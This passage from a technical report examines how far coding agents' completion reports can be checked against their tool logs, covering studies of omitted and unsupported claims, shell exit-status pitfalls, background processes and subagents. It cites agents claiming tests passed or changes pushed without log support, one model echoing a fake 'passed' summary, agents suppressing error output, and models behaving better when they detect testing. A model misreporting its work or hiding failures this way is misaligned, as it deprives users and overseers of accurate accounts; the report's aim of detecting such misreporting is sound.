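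1. A model extracted facts from the full record of the agent's work, such as a failed attempt or an unresolved risk.
2. It turned a sample of these facts into questions with reference answers.
3. A reader model answered the questions from the user's instructions and the agent's reports so far. It then answered the same questions from other versions of the record.
4. A judge model gave each answer full, half or no credit.

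Across 4,799 questions, the scores were:

| What the reader saw | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

When Xu and colleagues put the questions to a copy of the agent at the same stage of its work, it scored 93.6%, so the agents still had the information when they wrote their reports. The gap also appeared when the work was good. In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, readers of the reports scored 57.1% at the final stage, compared with 91.9% for readers of the full record.

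Most of the loss came from facts that the reports mentioned in too little detail. Two people examined 195 facts that readers could not recover from the reports. In the weighted sample, one attributed 55.4% of the loss to too little detail and 42.1% to facts that the reports omitted. The other's figures were 59.2% and 33.7%.

One agent wrote two test scripts while fixing Django, a web framework. One script captured the settings passed to a database program, and the other tried the connection with and without a password. The agent's report mentioned a test with a fake database program but didn't make clear that there were two scripts or what each one did. A more serious omission occurred in another Django task, where the agent found that, for some sites, a password change could cause a server error when the user returned on another device, but didn't convey this in any of its reports.

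Agents' reports lose information partly because of what the agents choose to include, not only because of the reports' length. When Xu and colleagues added another mention of each of 99 facts that reports had mentioned too briefly, readers' scores did not improve. Adding evidence from the record instead produced scores 18.9 percentage points higher than adding a mention did, although the method had access to the reference answers when selecting that evidence. In a separate test, a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about their original length, and scores rose from 67.2% to 75.5%.

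Because the questions come from the agent's record, they may ask for details users don't need, such as what a temporary script was for. To test this, Xu and colleagues had two models label a sample of questions by whether the answer would matter to someone supervising the work. On the 125 questions that both models labeled relevant, readers of the reports scored 55.3% and readers of the full record scored 91.4%. No person made these judgments. The main measurement also used one model, HY4-preview, to write the questions, answer them and do much of the grading. Repeating the measurement with DeepSeek in all these roles produced a gap of 39.8 points, close to the original 40.7. The sample of tasks was not random and included too few difficult ones.

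### Reports in everyday programming

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, in which programmers used coding agents in their own repositories. Claude Code was used in 82.9% of the sessions. A model extracted the claims from the agent's last message in each session. A program then used any file names and commands in each claim to match it to at most one tool call. A model handled most of the remaining claims.

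On average, the claims referred to 9.4% of the tool calls in a session. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call the rest "omission", but it mostly measures how brief the reports are. The median session had 59 tool calls, and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one call, so four claims can cover at most 7% of a 59-call session. An accurate sentence such as "I fixed the login bug" might summarise 30 calls but match only one. Few users would want a report that lists every file the agent opened.

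In sessions where the programmer later changed or removed the agent's code, the missing share was only 1.6 percentage points higher. A brief report is therefore a weak sign that something went wrong.

In the study, the model found no support in the log for 35.3% of claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from this figure, including about the rate of false reporting, because the model failed a check against a human reader. The reader, who did not see the model's verdicts, judged whether any action in the log supported each of 99 of the claims that the program had passed to the model.

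| | Model found support | Model found no support |
|---|---|---|
| Human found support | 29 | 7 |
| Human found no support | 37 | 26 |

The model and the human agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, compared with about 45 expected by chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.185). In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model judged the claim supported and the human did not. For this reason, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe 35.3% as a lower bound on unsupported claims. The human verdicts can't provide a better estimate for all reports, because the sample excluded claims that the program had matched by name and was drawn separately from each of the model's verdict categories.

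Some unsupported claims may be true, so even an accurate count of them could overstate the number of false claims. One agent reported that it had modified 39 files, but its log showed only a handful of file edits and a commit. A script could have changed the other files, so the right verdict is "log cannot decide". Other claims in the sample are harder to defend. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which the only commands it ran searched the text of test files. Another said that it had pushed changes to a remote repository, but its log contained no `git push`.

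Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types, such as "read" and "write", and calculated:

`repair = (LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)) / |R|`

Here `LCS` is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, and `|R|` is the number of steps in the report. A positive score means the report resembles the plan more than what the agent did. Scores rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back toward abandoned plans.

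The formula accounts for part of this pattern. The score can be positive only when an agent departs from its plan. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so any series of steps that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log. Some increase could therefore appear even if agents ignored their plans when they wrote their reports.

### Complaints from programmers

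Another way to find false reports in real use is to look for users who objected to them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, did this with 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They define misalignment as a breakdown between programmer and agent that becomes visible when the programmer corrects the agent or pushes back. GPT-5.4 carried out three steps:

1. It read each session and recorded every such episode, with quotations as evidence.
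2. It discarded episodes that the evidence did not support, which left 16,118 of 29,896.
3. It labelled each remaining episode by what had gone wrong. An episode could have more than one label.

Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 episodes to be genuine. GPT-5.4 labelled 22.58% of all episodes as inaccurate self-reporting, making it the third most common problem, after breaking the programmer's explicit rules and misreading what the programmer wanted. Typically, an agent says that an upload, test or deployment succeeded, and the programmer replies that it did not.

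The 23% figure is a share of visible complaints, not of sessions or reports, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work. It leaves out every false report that nobody noticed or mentioned. Programmers are likely to notice when an agent says a button works and it doesn't, but much less likely to notice when it skips 40 files in a review it reports as complete, which is the kind of false claim OverclaimBench measures. The label also covers honest mistakes about whether a fix would work. In those cases the log may contain nothing that contradicts the report, because the evidence against it appeared only when the programmer tried the result.

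Inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.66% of episodes with command-line agents and 20.36% of those with agents built into code editors. Its share of all episodes grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the number of episodes per user message fell. The growth was not statistically significant within either group, so the shift toward command-line agents may explain some of it. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from SWE-chat, so their results are not independent of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's.

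### Figures from AI companies

AI companies now run their own tests for false completion claims and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the problems it found in coding traffic.

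In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and some features are missing. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39% of all its runs. This is compatible with the low rate in Anthropic's test, where the session contains visible failures and an honest model only has to mention them. An agent that skips files in a long review gets no error message, so it has to keep track of what it has not read. A low rate on tests like Anthropic's is therefore weak evidence about how often agents falsely claim full coverage.

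Companies also test for dishonesty that has little to do with reports of completed work. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often following instructions to lie.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of whether the model deceives users, one about coding and one with a broken search tool. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover every kind of misaligned behaviour, so the improvement may not apply to false reports.

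OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section on "blocker deception". OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so the same model may report obstacles less reliably in a harness without those instructions.

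Reports may also match the log more often in a company's own tests than in ordinary use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. A model that detects a test may report its failures more carefully than it would to a user.

Matching a report's claims to log entries would not catch obstacles that the report leaves out. A checker can also start from the log, list the calls that returned errors, and look for each one in the report. Many errors are harmless, such as a mistyped command that the agent quickly corrected, so someone still has to decide which ones the user needed to hear about.

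## Shell commands that bundle several actions under one exit status

In the billing example, the log has one exit status each for `pytest tests/billing | tail -5` and `python migrate.py; echo done`, although each line contains two commands. The harness passes the whole line to a shell, which runs both commands and returns a single exit status. The symbol between the commands determines which one that status comes from.

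Agents usually bundle several actions into one shell call. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 simulated office work. Between 88% and 97% of shell calls, depending on the benchmark and the other tools available, combined commands or used a construct such as a loop or a multi-line script. The median call contained between 1.5 and 4 commands. The percentages include some harmless cases, such as a single program that receives several lines of text, so they overstate how often a call hides a command's exit status.

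### How the shell chooses a status

The rules in POSIX, The Open Group's standard for Unix-like shells, agree with the manual for Bash, a widely used shell. Commands joined with `|` form a pipeline, and commands or pipelines joined with `;`, `&&`, `||` or `&` form a list. A line break has the same effect as a semicolon, according to *Lists of Commands*, a page of GNU's Bash manual. For a background command started with `&`, the shell returns 0 at once.

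In the table, "succeeded" means only that a command returned 0, and "failed" means it returned any other number. Every row except the last is for Bash with its default options.

| Line | What runs | Status returned | If the status is 0 | If it is not 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a; b` | `a`, then `b` | `b`'s | `b` succeeded; `a` unknown | `b` failed; `a` unknown |
| `a && b` | `a`, then `b` only if `a` succeeded | That of the last command run | Both succeeded | `a` failed and `b` never ran, or `a` succeeded and `b` failed |
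| `a \|\| b` | `a`, then `b` only if `a` failed | That of the last command run | `a` succeeded and `b` never ran, or `a` failed and `b` succeeded | Both failed |
| `a \|\| true` | `a`, then `true` only if `a` failed | Always 0 | `a` unknown | Does not occur |
| `a \| b` | Both, at the same time | `b`'s | `b` succeeded; `a` unknown | `b` failed; `a` unknown |
| `a \| b` with `pipefail` | Both, at the same time | That of the rightmost command that failed, or 0 | Both succeeded | At least one failed |

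The difference between `&&` and `;` grows with the length of the line. If `a && b && c` returns 0, all three commands succeeded, but a 0 from `a; b; c` shows only that `c` did. A failure of the `&&` line is less informative, because any of the three may have failed, and the commands after the failed one never ran.

A line that mixes `&&` and `||` can return a misleading exit status. For example, an agent might write `pytest && echo PASS || echo FAIL`. The shell works from left to right, so if the tests fail, it skips the first `echo` and runs the second, which prints "FAIL" and returns 0. The line returns 0 whether the tests pass or fail, so only the output shows the result.

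A `for` loop returns the exit status of the last command it runs, so a loop that runs ten scripts can return 0 after nine of them fail. An `if` statement returns 0 when its condition is false and it has no other branch. The line `if [ -d tests/billing ]; then pytest tests/billing; fi` therefore returns 0 both when the tests pass and when the folder doesn't exist.

### The tests and the migration in the billing log

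The exit status of entry 1, `pytest tests/billing | tail -5`, comes from `tail`, which returns 0 if it prints its input successfully, even if every billing test failed. The output field is more useful because `pytest` normally ends with a summary of how many tests passed and failed, and `tail -5` keeps the last five lines. If the log contains that output, a checker can read the result there. If it contains only the exit status, the verdict on "they passed" remains "log cannot decide".

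In entry 2, `python migrate.py; echo done`, the exit status of 0 comes from `echo`, and the shell prints "done" even if the migration has crashed. A Python script that crashes usually prints an error trace first. If the output contains a trace followed by "done", the migration probably failed. If it contains only "done", a crash is less likely, but a script can also fail without printing anything, so the log doesn't show whether the migration succeeded.

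The entry would have been much stronger evidence if `&&` had joined the two commands. In `python migrate.py && echo done`, the shell prints "done" only if `migrate.py` returns 0. Even then, the checker would have to look at the database to see whether it had changed.

### A test command that ran no tests

On July 14, 2026, the maintainers of pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, moved a group of tests from `tests/ifds` to `tests/analysis/ifds`. The project's `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions that coding agents load at the start of a session, still gave `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for running them. The maintainers edited the file twice more without correcting that line.

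Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues studied what agents do with this instruction and two other outdated ones from real projects in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026). They planted small bugs to create 22 tasks, and gave each task to Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code. Each run used the outdated instruction, a corrected version, or no such instruction. They repeated each combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs.

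| Outdated instruction | Project | Tasks | Runs that used the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | pyflow | 8 | 78 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | aghub | 8 | 55 of 80 |
| Location of a piece of code | cog | 6 | 0 of 84 |

Agents followed an instruction when it came up in their task. Every pyflow task ended with running the tests, but no cog task required the file that had moved.

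In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the outdated command, at least one call to the old folder ran no tests. `pytest` exited with an error each time, but every agent that ran the command had piped its output through `tail` or `head`, so the calls returned a status of 0 and Claude Code flagged none of them. For Sonnet, the first such call always printed that the folder was missing and that no tests had run.

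In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of its bug fix ran no tests, compared with none of its 40 runs with the corrected command. In 16 of the 38 runs where Haiku used the old path, it made the failure harder to see by adding `2>/dev/null`. This discards anything a program sends to standard error, the separate channel for error messages, so those messages never reach the harness and can't appear in the log.

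In 76 of the 78 runs that used the old test path, the agents recovered by later running tests from somewhere else, typically within two calls. They fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs with the outdated command and in 79 of 80 with the corrected one. In four of the eight pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced exactly the same code change, whichever version of the instruction it had. Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run with the outdated command (an average of 7.8, compared with 5.8), though Mehtiyev and colleagues treat that difference as exploratory. They could not detect a difference for Haiku, whose runs varied much more.

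Whether the agent told the user about the missing folder depended on when it ran into the problem. When the bug report identified the faulty function, Sonnet usually ran into the problem while checking its fix, and it mentioned the folder in 17 of 20 final reports. When the bug report was vague, Sonnet ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned it in none of 20 reports. Haiku mentioned it in 3 of 38 reports. No agent corrected an instruction file in the 732 runs, but nobody had asked them to.

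The study shows how easily a checker could accept a false report of passing tests. A program that searches the log for a test command with status 0 would find one in many of these runs, with the right tool name and the documented folder, before the agent had tested anything. If `tests/billing` had moved in the billing example, entry 1 would have the same text and status. The study doesn't measure how often agents make such false reports, and its three cases, from one company's models in one harness, are too few to estimate a general rate.

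Pipes also hide failures in other kinds of work. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) replayed commands from public agent runs that had stalled while waiting for someone to type an answer. When they closed the commands' input so no answer could come, 41 commands returned 0. Twelve of those had not done their work, and six printed a failure message, but a pipe kept the failure out of the exit status.

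A hidden failure can also lead an agent to claim falsely that nothing exists. In an example adapted from CLI Agent Spec's *Exit Code Masking in Shell Pipelines*, an agent runs `list-users | jq '.data[]?.id'` to extract user ids from a service's reply. The service has rejected the request because the agent has sent too many, so its reply contains only an error message. `jq` finds no ids, prints nothing and returns 0. The agent then reports that there are no users, and the log appears to support that claim.

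### Recovering the missing statuses

The simplest fix for pipes is `pipefail`, listed in the last row of the table of rules. GNU's *The Set Builtin* describes it as off by default. With it on, entry 1 would have returned a failing status if any test had failed. Atlassian's *Pipelines builds succeeds even on command failure* recommends it for Bitbucket Pipelines, a build service that otherwise marks a step as successful when an early command in a pipe fails. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that harnesses turn it on, though they didn't test this. If the agent has also discarded the error messages, the status will show that something failed, but nobody will be able to read why.

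`pipefail` can also report a failure when a pipeline has done what the user wanted. The program `yes` prints the letter "y" forever, and in `yes | head -n1`, `head` prints one line and exits. When `yes` next tries to write, nothing is reading its output, and the operating system stops it with a signal. Wooledge (2017), in *pipefail with SIGPIPE/EPIPE*, shows that `yes` then returns 141 and `head` returns 0. With `pipefail`, the whole line returns 141 even though it printed what the user asked for. Wooledge considers this correct, since the user asked for a failure whenever any command returns a non-zero status. *Effective handling of the SIGPIPE informational signal* calls it questionable, because the signal normally means only that the reading program needs no more input.

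This false failure doesn't happen every time. In a 2011 bug report to Red Hat, a user piped a system log into `head` with `pipefail` on. The pipeline returned 141 when `head` took one line and 0 when it took up to 111,111 lines. A maintainer could not reproduce the problem. If the first program finishes writing before `head` exits, it never receives the signal, so the result can depend on timing and on the length of the text. A checker should not treat 141 from a program that feeds `head` as evidence that the agent's work failed. `tail` doesn't cause this problem because it reads to the end of its input.

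The search tool `grep` creates a similar difficulty because it returns 1 when it finds no match. Under `pipefail`, a pipeline that uses `grep` to count the remaining uses of an old function fails when none are left, even though having none left may be what the agent wanted.

Not every shell has the `pipefail` option. Fan and colleagues' harness runs each line through `/bin/sh`, which on some Linux systems is dash, a small shell. In *jobs*, Novakovic (2022) proposed adding `pipefail` to dash, and the discussion was still open in 2024. A shell without the option stops with an error when a line tries to set it, so a harness that adds the setting to every line must first make sure that its shell supports it.

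Bash also has a variable, `PIPESTATUS`, that lists the exit status of each command in the most recent foreground pipeline, according to GNU's *Bash Variables*. After entry 1, the values `1 0` would mean that `pytest` ran and some tests failed, while `tail` succeeded. This is better evidence than `pipefail` gives because it identifies which command failed, so a checker can ignore a 141 from a command piped into `head`.

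The harness has to save the list of exit statuses immediately, since the next command overwrites it. Reading the list at the end of a line captures only the statuses from the last pipeline. For entry 2, that would return the 0 from `echo` and lose the status of the migration. If the harness prints the list with another `echo`, that command also returns 0, so the harness must save the original exit status first.

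The option `set -e` makes the shell stop at the first failure in a line such as `a; b; c`, but it has a long list of exceptions, including commands in the condition of an `if` and commands before the last `&&` or `||`. Jane Street's *when bash scripts bite* gives examples of failures that go undetected even when a script uses both `set -e` and `pipefail`. For example, `export foo="$(/bin/false)"` runs a program that always fails and saves its output in a variable, but the line returns 0 because `export` itself succeeds. Without `export`, the same assignment would return the program's failing status.

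### One command per call

A harness could avoid bundled statuses by requiring a separate call for each command, but in practice such rules leave room for exceptions. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks (2026)* uses a harness whose instructions require exactly one command per turn but allow several to be joined by `&&` or `||`. If the commands are joined only by `&&`, a 0 means that all of them succeeded. With `||`, a 0 can also mean that one command failed and a later one succeeded.

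The same harness starts a fresh shell for every call, so changing folders in one call doesn't affect the next. To run a program in another folder, an agent must either change folders and run the program in the same call, as in `cd billing && pytest`, or give the full path. A stricter rule would work better with a tool that takes the folder as a separate argument, as in the log entry for `sed` near the start.

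Separate calls also take extra time and tokens. Mak and colleagues compared agents that had only a shell with agents that had only specialised tools, which they called one at a time. The shell agents scored 22 to 25 percentage points higher on one benchmark and 5 to 7 points higher on the other, and used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. The researchers didn't test a shell limited to one command per call, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from bundling. The results still suggest that developers will be reluctant to forbid bundling.

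Even a single command can return 0 without doing its job. Yang and colleagues tested 156 commands that normally ask a question before acting, with the input closed so no answer could arrive. Eighteen returned 0 without performing the requested action. One of these, `docker system prune`, normally deletes unused data after asking for confirmation, but it deleted nothing. Seven of the eight harnesses they tested close the input like this when no terminal is attached. A checker who sees only the command and the 0 could wrongly conclude that the agent had freed the disk space.

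### Parsing the line

Code can apply the table of rules to a log automatically. POSIX includes a formal grammar for the shell language, and a parser based on it can split a line into its parts and work out how they are joined. It can then combine that structure with the recorded status. For the line

`cd /srv/billing && pytest tests/billing | tail -5`

the parser finds a `cd` command joined by `&&` to a pipeline of two commands. If the line returned 0 without `pipefail`, the checker can label the parts as follows:

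| Command | What the checker knows |
|---|---|
| `cd /srv/billing` | Ran and returned 0 |
| `pytest tests/billing` | Status unknown |
| `tail -5` | Ran and returned 0 |

A simpler program can at least warn about suspicious lines. The *risky-shell-pipe* rule for Ansible, an automation tool, flags shell tasks that use a pipe without setting `pipefail`. A log checker could use the same test to decide when an exit status of 0 needs a closer look.

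Parsing shows how the commands fit together, but often not what they did. The shell replaces variables and other placeholders with their values immediately before it runs a command, so the text in the log may not contain the name of the program at all. Some common cases are:

| Logged text | What the checker would also need |
|---|---|
| `$RUNNER tests/billing` | The value of `RUNNER` at that moment |
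| `./check.sh` | The contents of the script when it ran |
| `make test` | The project's makefile, which defines what `test` does |
| `lint` | The alias, function or program that had this name |
| `if [ -d tests/billing ]; then pytest tests/billing; fi` | Whether the folder existed |

Scripts are harder to check because an agent can edit them between calls. If it changes `check.sh` after a successful run, a checker who opens the file later won't see the version that ran. `make` can also return 0 without running anything, because it skips work that it considers up to date. In some projects, a stray file named `test` is enough to cause this with `make test`.

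Command names are also an unreliable guide to what ran. *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization (2020)* collected 2.2 million definitions of aliases, or user-defined names for commands, from files on GitHub. Aliases matter less for agents than for people because Bash ignores them by default when it runs a script or a command passed to it by a program. But Bash still runs a function instead of a program with the same name, and if several programs share a name, it uses its search path to choose one.

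A common command can also do very different things. *FACET (2026)* classified 39,136 shell commands from successful agent runs and found that `cat`, `python3` and `ls` made up 69.5% of them. `cat` can display a file or, with a redirection, create one. *FACET* therefore classified commands by their arguments, redirections and script contents as well as their names, but its parser could not fully recover commands that scripts built at runtime.

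More powerful analysis doesn't remove this limit. *ShellFuzzer (2024)* discusses ABash, a program that looks for bugs in Bash scripts without running them. ABash found bugs in open-source projects, but it may miss problems or give false warnings because much of a script's behaviour is decided only when it runs. The clearest example is `eval`, which runs text as a new command line. If a program downloads that text or assembles it from variables, a parser has nothing to parse until the shell runs it.

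### Tracing what the shell ran

A harness can record some of the missing information by running the line with `set -x`. Bash then prints each simple command, with its variables filled in, just before running it. For `$RUNNER tests/billing`, the trace would contain the program's actual name. For the `if` statement in the table, a trace without a `pytest` line would show that the shell never started the tests.

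A trace can also show where a line stopped. Suppose that `python migrate.py && echo done` returned 1 and the trace contained only this:

`+ python migrate.py`

If `&&` joins the migration to `echo` and the trace shows only the migration, the migration must have failed. Entry 2 used a semicolon instead, so its trace would contain both commands whether or not the migration worked. A trace records each command just before it starts but not its exit status, so a checker needs to know the rules for `;`, `&&` and `||` to interpret it.

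By default, the trace goes to standard error, where it mixes with the programs' own messages. If an agent groups several commands and discards the group's standard error, it can discard the trace too. Bash's `BASH_XTRACEFD` setting sends the trace to a separate file or channel. A harness can also export the shell's options so that Bash scripts started from the command line produce their own traces.

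Tracing records only the commands that the shell itself runs. It would show that `migrate.py` and `pytest` started, but not which tables the script changed or what `pytest` did next. The expanded text may also include passwords or access keys that the agent had kept in variables, so a log with traces needs more protection than one without.

### Reading a test run from its log

For test runs, a checker has better evidence than the exit status, because test programs normally print what they did. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs software projects and judges success by whether the test run went through its complete life cycle, not by the exit code alone. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) gives an installing agent a similar rule. The agent is finished only when the test command writes a results file containing at least one test case, and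 it must continue if the output says "no tests ran". Failing tests are acceptable because the agent's job is only to get the tests running.

To check a claim that tests passed, the following rules cover most cases:

1. Find out which program returned the status. If it was `pytest` itself, 1 means that some tests failed and 5 means that it found none, according to pytest's *Exit codes*. A 0 rules out failed tests, but `pytest` may have skipped some or all of them. If it was `tail`, `echo` or `true`, ignore it.
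2. Look for a number of tests greater than zero, and compare it with earlier runs. If a project has 400 tests and the agent's run included three, "the tests pass" is too broad a claim.
3. Look for the closing summary. If it is missing, the run may have stopped early, or the agent may have cut the output with `head`.
4. Check that the test program printed the summary. In *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, the model GLM-5.3 had already seen five tests pass when the harness reminded it to answer with a command. In one of four attempts, it wrote `echo "5 passed in 0.74s"`. The original result was real, but anyone who searches the log for summaries would count two test runs.
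5. Compare the folder and any filters in the command with the claim, and make sure that the run came after the agent's last relevant edit.

A results file is stronger evidence than printed text if the harness records when the test program wrote the file. Otherwise, a file left over from an earlier run can look like a new result.

For entry 1 of the billing log, these rules mean reading the five lines that `tail` printed. Assuming that the agent made no later changes to the code, the verdict depends on the summary:

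| Summary in the output | "I ran the billing tests" | "They passed" |
|---|---|---|
| `44 passed in 6.12s` | Supported | Supported |
| `3 failed, 41 passed in 6.40s` | Supported | Contradicted |
| `no tests ran in 0.01s` | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| `44 skipped in 0.20s` | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| No summary | Log cannot decide | Log cannot decide |

In the fourth case, even the exit status of `pytest` itself, without `tail`, would have been 0 and looked like a pass.

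## Background processes and delegated work

Entry 3 of the billing log, `./serve.sh &`, returned 0 at once, as every background command does. It would have returned 0 even if `serve.sh` did not exist, because the shell creates a copy of itself to run the script, and the missing-file error occurs only in that copy. A checker needs evidence from later in the log to learn what happened to the service.

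A command can end up in the background in three ways:

| How it got there | What the log records at the time | Where its ending can appear |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ended the line with `&` | Exit status 0 from the shell | Only in a check that the agent makes itself |
| The agent used the harness's background option | A task id | In a later call that asks about the task, or a message from the harness |
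| The harness moved a running command | A notice that the command is still running, with a task id | The same places |

The exit status is easiest to lose when an agent runs a command in the background with `&`. Bash's `wait` command can collect the status, but only in the shell that started the process. Anthropic says Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process, so a `wait` in the agent's next call has nothing to collect. To keep the status, the agent has to save it in the original command, for example with `(python migrate.py; echo $? > migrate.status) &`, and read the file later.

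### How harnesses handle long commands

Claude Code gives an ordinary shell command two minutes by default, and the agent can ask for up to ten. When the time runs out, the harness normally moves the command to the background, where it keeps running. The agent receives a tool result with a notice that the command did not complete, a task id, and the path of the output file. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the user can also press Ctrl+B to move a running command to the background.

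Suppose a test run takes eight minutes and the agent leaves the default time limit in place. The log will contain a `pytest` call whose result is a notice that the command is still running. If the agent then writes that the tests pass, a checker that looks for a test command without an error will accept the claim, even though the tests had not finished when the harness wrote that entry.

OpenDev decides whether to run a command in the background before starting it. Bui describes 16 text patterns for commands that start common kinds of server. If a command matches one, the harness runs it in the background, whatever the agent requested, so the arguments in the log may not show how the command ran. The harness stops other commands after 60 seconds without output or 600 seconds in total. An earlier version had a single fixed time limit, which development servers always reached because they are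 meant to keep running. Since the patterns match only the text of the command, a server started by a script with an unusual name could still run in the foreground and reach one of the limits.

Docker's agent has a separate tool for background jobs that returns a job id immediately, according to *Background Jobs Tool*. In Clawdbot, another agent harness, the *Bash tool* moves a command to the background after 10 seconds by default and kills it after 30 minutes. The same command could therefore return a finished result in one harness and a job id in another.

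OpenDev tracks each background task as running, completed, failed or killed. It has no "ready" state, so a server that is answering requests and one that is stuck loading its settings both appear as "running". The agent can retrieve the last 100 lines of a task's output, but if the server prints a line for every request, those lines may no longer include a startup error.

### From launch to shutdown

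A server accepts network connections on a port, a numbered address on the machine. Normally only one process at a time can listen on a given port. The stages of a server's life need different evidence:

| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Launched | A process identifier from the operating system, or a task id from the harness |
| Still starting | A later poll that finds the process alive, and startup messages in its output file |
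| Ready | A port check that finds the new process listening |
| Serving | A correct answer to a request |
| Crashed | A later poll that finds the process gone, a failing exit status, or an error trace in the output file |
| Killed at the end of the session | A notice from the harness, or a check made after the session |

A check made too soon after launch can miss a failure. A poll after one second may find a process running that will crash four seconds later, when it fails to connect to its database. Some servers also answer a simple health check before the rest of the program works. If an agent says that the billing service can issue invoices again, a request for an invoice is much better evidence than a request for the home page.

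Output files can also leave the cause of a crash unclear. Claude Code has an optional memory limit for commands on Linux. If commands exceed it, the operating system kills one of them, and that command's result contains no reference to the limit.

An agent's statement that a server is running can be true when written but become false soon after. Docker ends all running jobs when the agent's session ends, and Claude Code stops its background tasks when it exits. In unattended sessions, Claude Code stops a background command after 30 minutes by default, or after 10 minutes in some single-prompt runs. The agent can request up to two hours when it starts the command. A user who opens the reported address the next morning may find nothing there, even if the log contains a successful request from the evening before.

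Processes can also outlast the program that started them. In E2B's sandboxes for running code, a background command keeps running after the client disconnects, until its own time limit expires. An agent that starts work in such a sandbox may find a server from an earlier session already using the port it needs.

### Whether the agent restarted the billing service

To restart a service, an agent has to stop the old process and get a new one running. Entry 3 records only the launch of a script. The script may stop the old process, but the log doesn't contain the script's text. After entry 3, the agent only sent emails and never checked on the service, so the verdict on "restarted the service" is "log cannot decide".

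A simple check might not have settled it. Suppose the agent had next requested the service's health page with `curl localhost:8080/health` and received "ok". The following sequence would produce that result without a restart:

1. The old process is still listening on port 8080.
2. The new process tries to use the same port, gets the error "address already in use", and exits.
3. The old process answers the health check.

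The log would show a launch with status 0 followed by a successful request, while customers were still using the old version of the billing service. If the migration in entry 2 had worked, that old version would also be running against a changed database.

A checker can rule out a reply from the old process if the log shows which process answered. Commands such as `lsof -i :8080` list the process listening on a port, and its start time should be later than the launch. The process ID may differ from the one the shell assigned to `serve.sh`, because the script can start the server as a separate process. A version number in the server's reply would also help if the update changed it. An agent can avoid the problem by stopping the old process and confirming that the port refuses connections before launching the new one.

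| What the log shows after entry 3 | Verdict on "restarted the service" |
|---|---|
| No check | Log cannot decide |
| The health page answers | Log cannot decide |
| The new process has exited and the old one is still listening | Contradicted |
| The health page answers, and the listening process started after entry 3 | Supported |

### When background work counts as finished

For tests, builds and other work that ends, a checker can require every claim of completion to be backed by a log entry, recorded after the launch, that shows the same task ended. The checker takes the task id from the launch, searches for it in the later entries up to the final report, and reads the matches to see what happened to the task.

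A call meant to wait for a background job to finish may return before it does. Docker's waiting tool returns the exit code if the job finishes, but by default it waits only 60 seconds. After that, it returns the output so far with a notice, and the job keeps running. The tool name in the log is the same in both cases.

The end of a background job may also appear outside the tool results. With Docker's `recall` option, the harness sends the agent a message containing the job's output when the job finishes. A program that reads only calls and their results would miss this message and wrongly report that the agent never learned how the job ended.

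If no log entry shows how the work ended, the verdict is "log cannot decide", because the work may have finished successfully without anyone checking. The checker can still tell the user that the agent had no basis in the log for its claim. If the output file still exists, the checker can read it and apply the rules for test runs or exit statuses.

### Subagents and their logs

An agent can also delegate part of its task to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation and tool calls. The parent's log records the instructions the parent gave and the summary it got back. In Claude Code, the parent doesn't see the subagent's intermediate calls or outputs. Claude Code also runs subagents in the background by default, so a launch entry shows only that the parent handed over the work.

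It is harder to confirm that delegated work finished than that a test run did, because the result of delegated work is another report. If a parent agent tells the user that it reviewed all 40 modules in a project, its log may show only that it asked a subagent for a review and received a message saying the review was complete. Checking the claim means comparing the parent's report with the subagent's summary, and then the summary with the subagent's tool calls.

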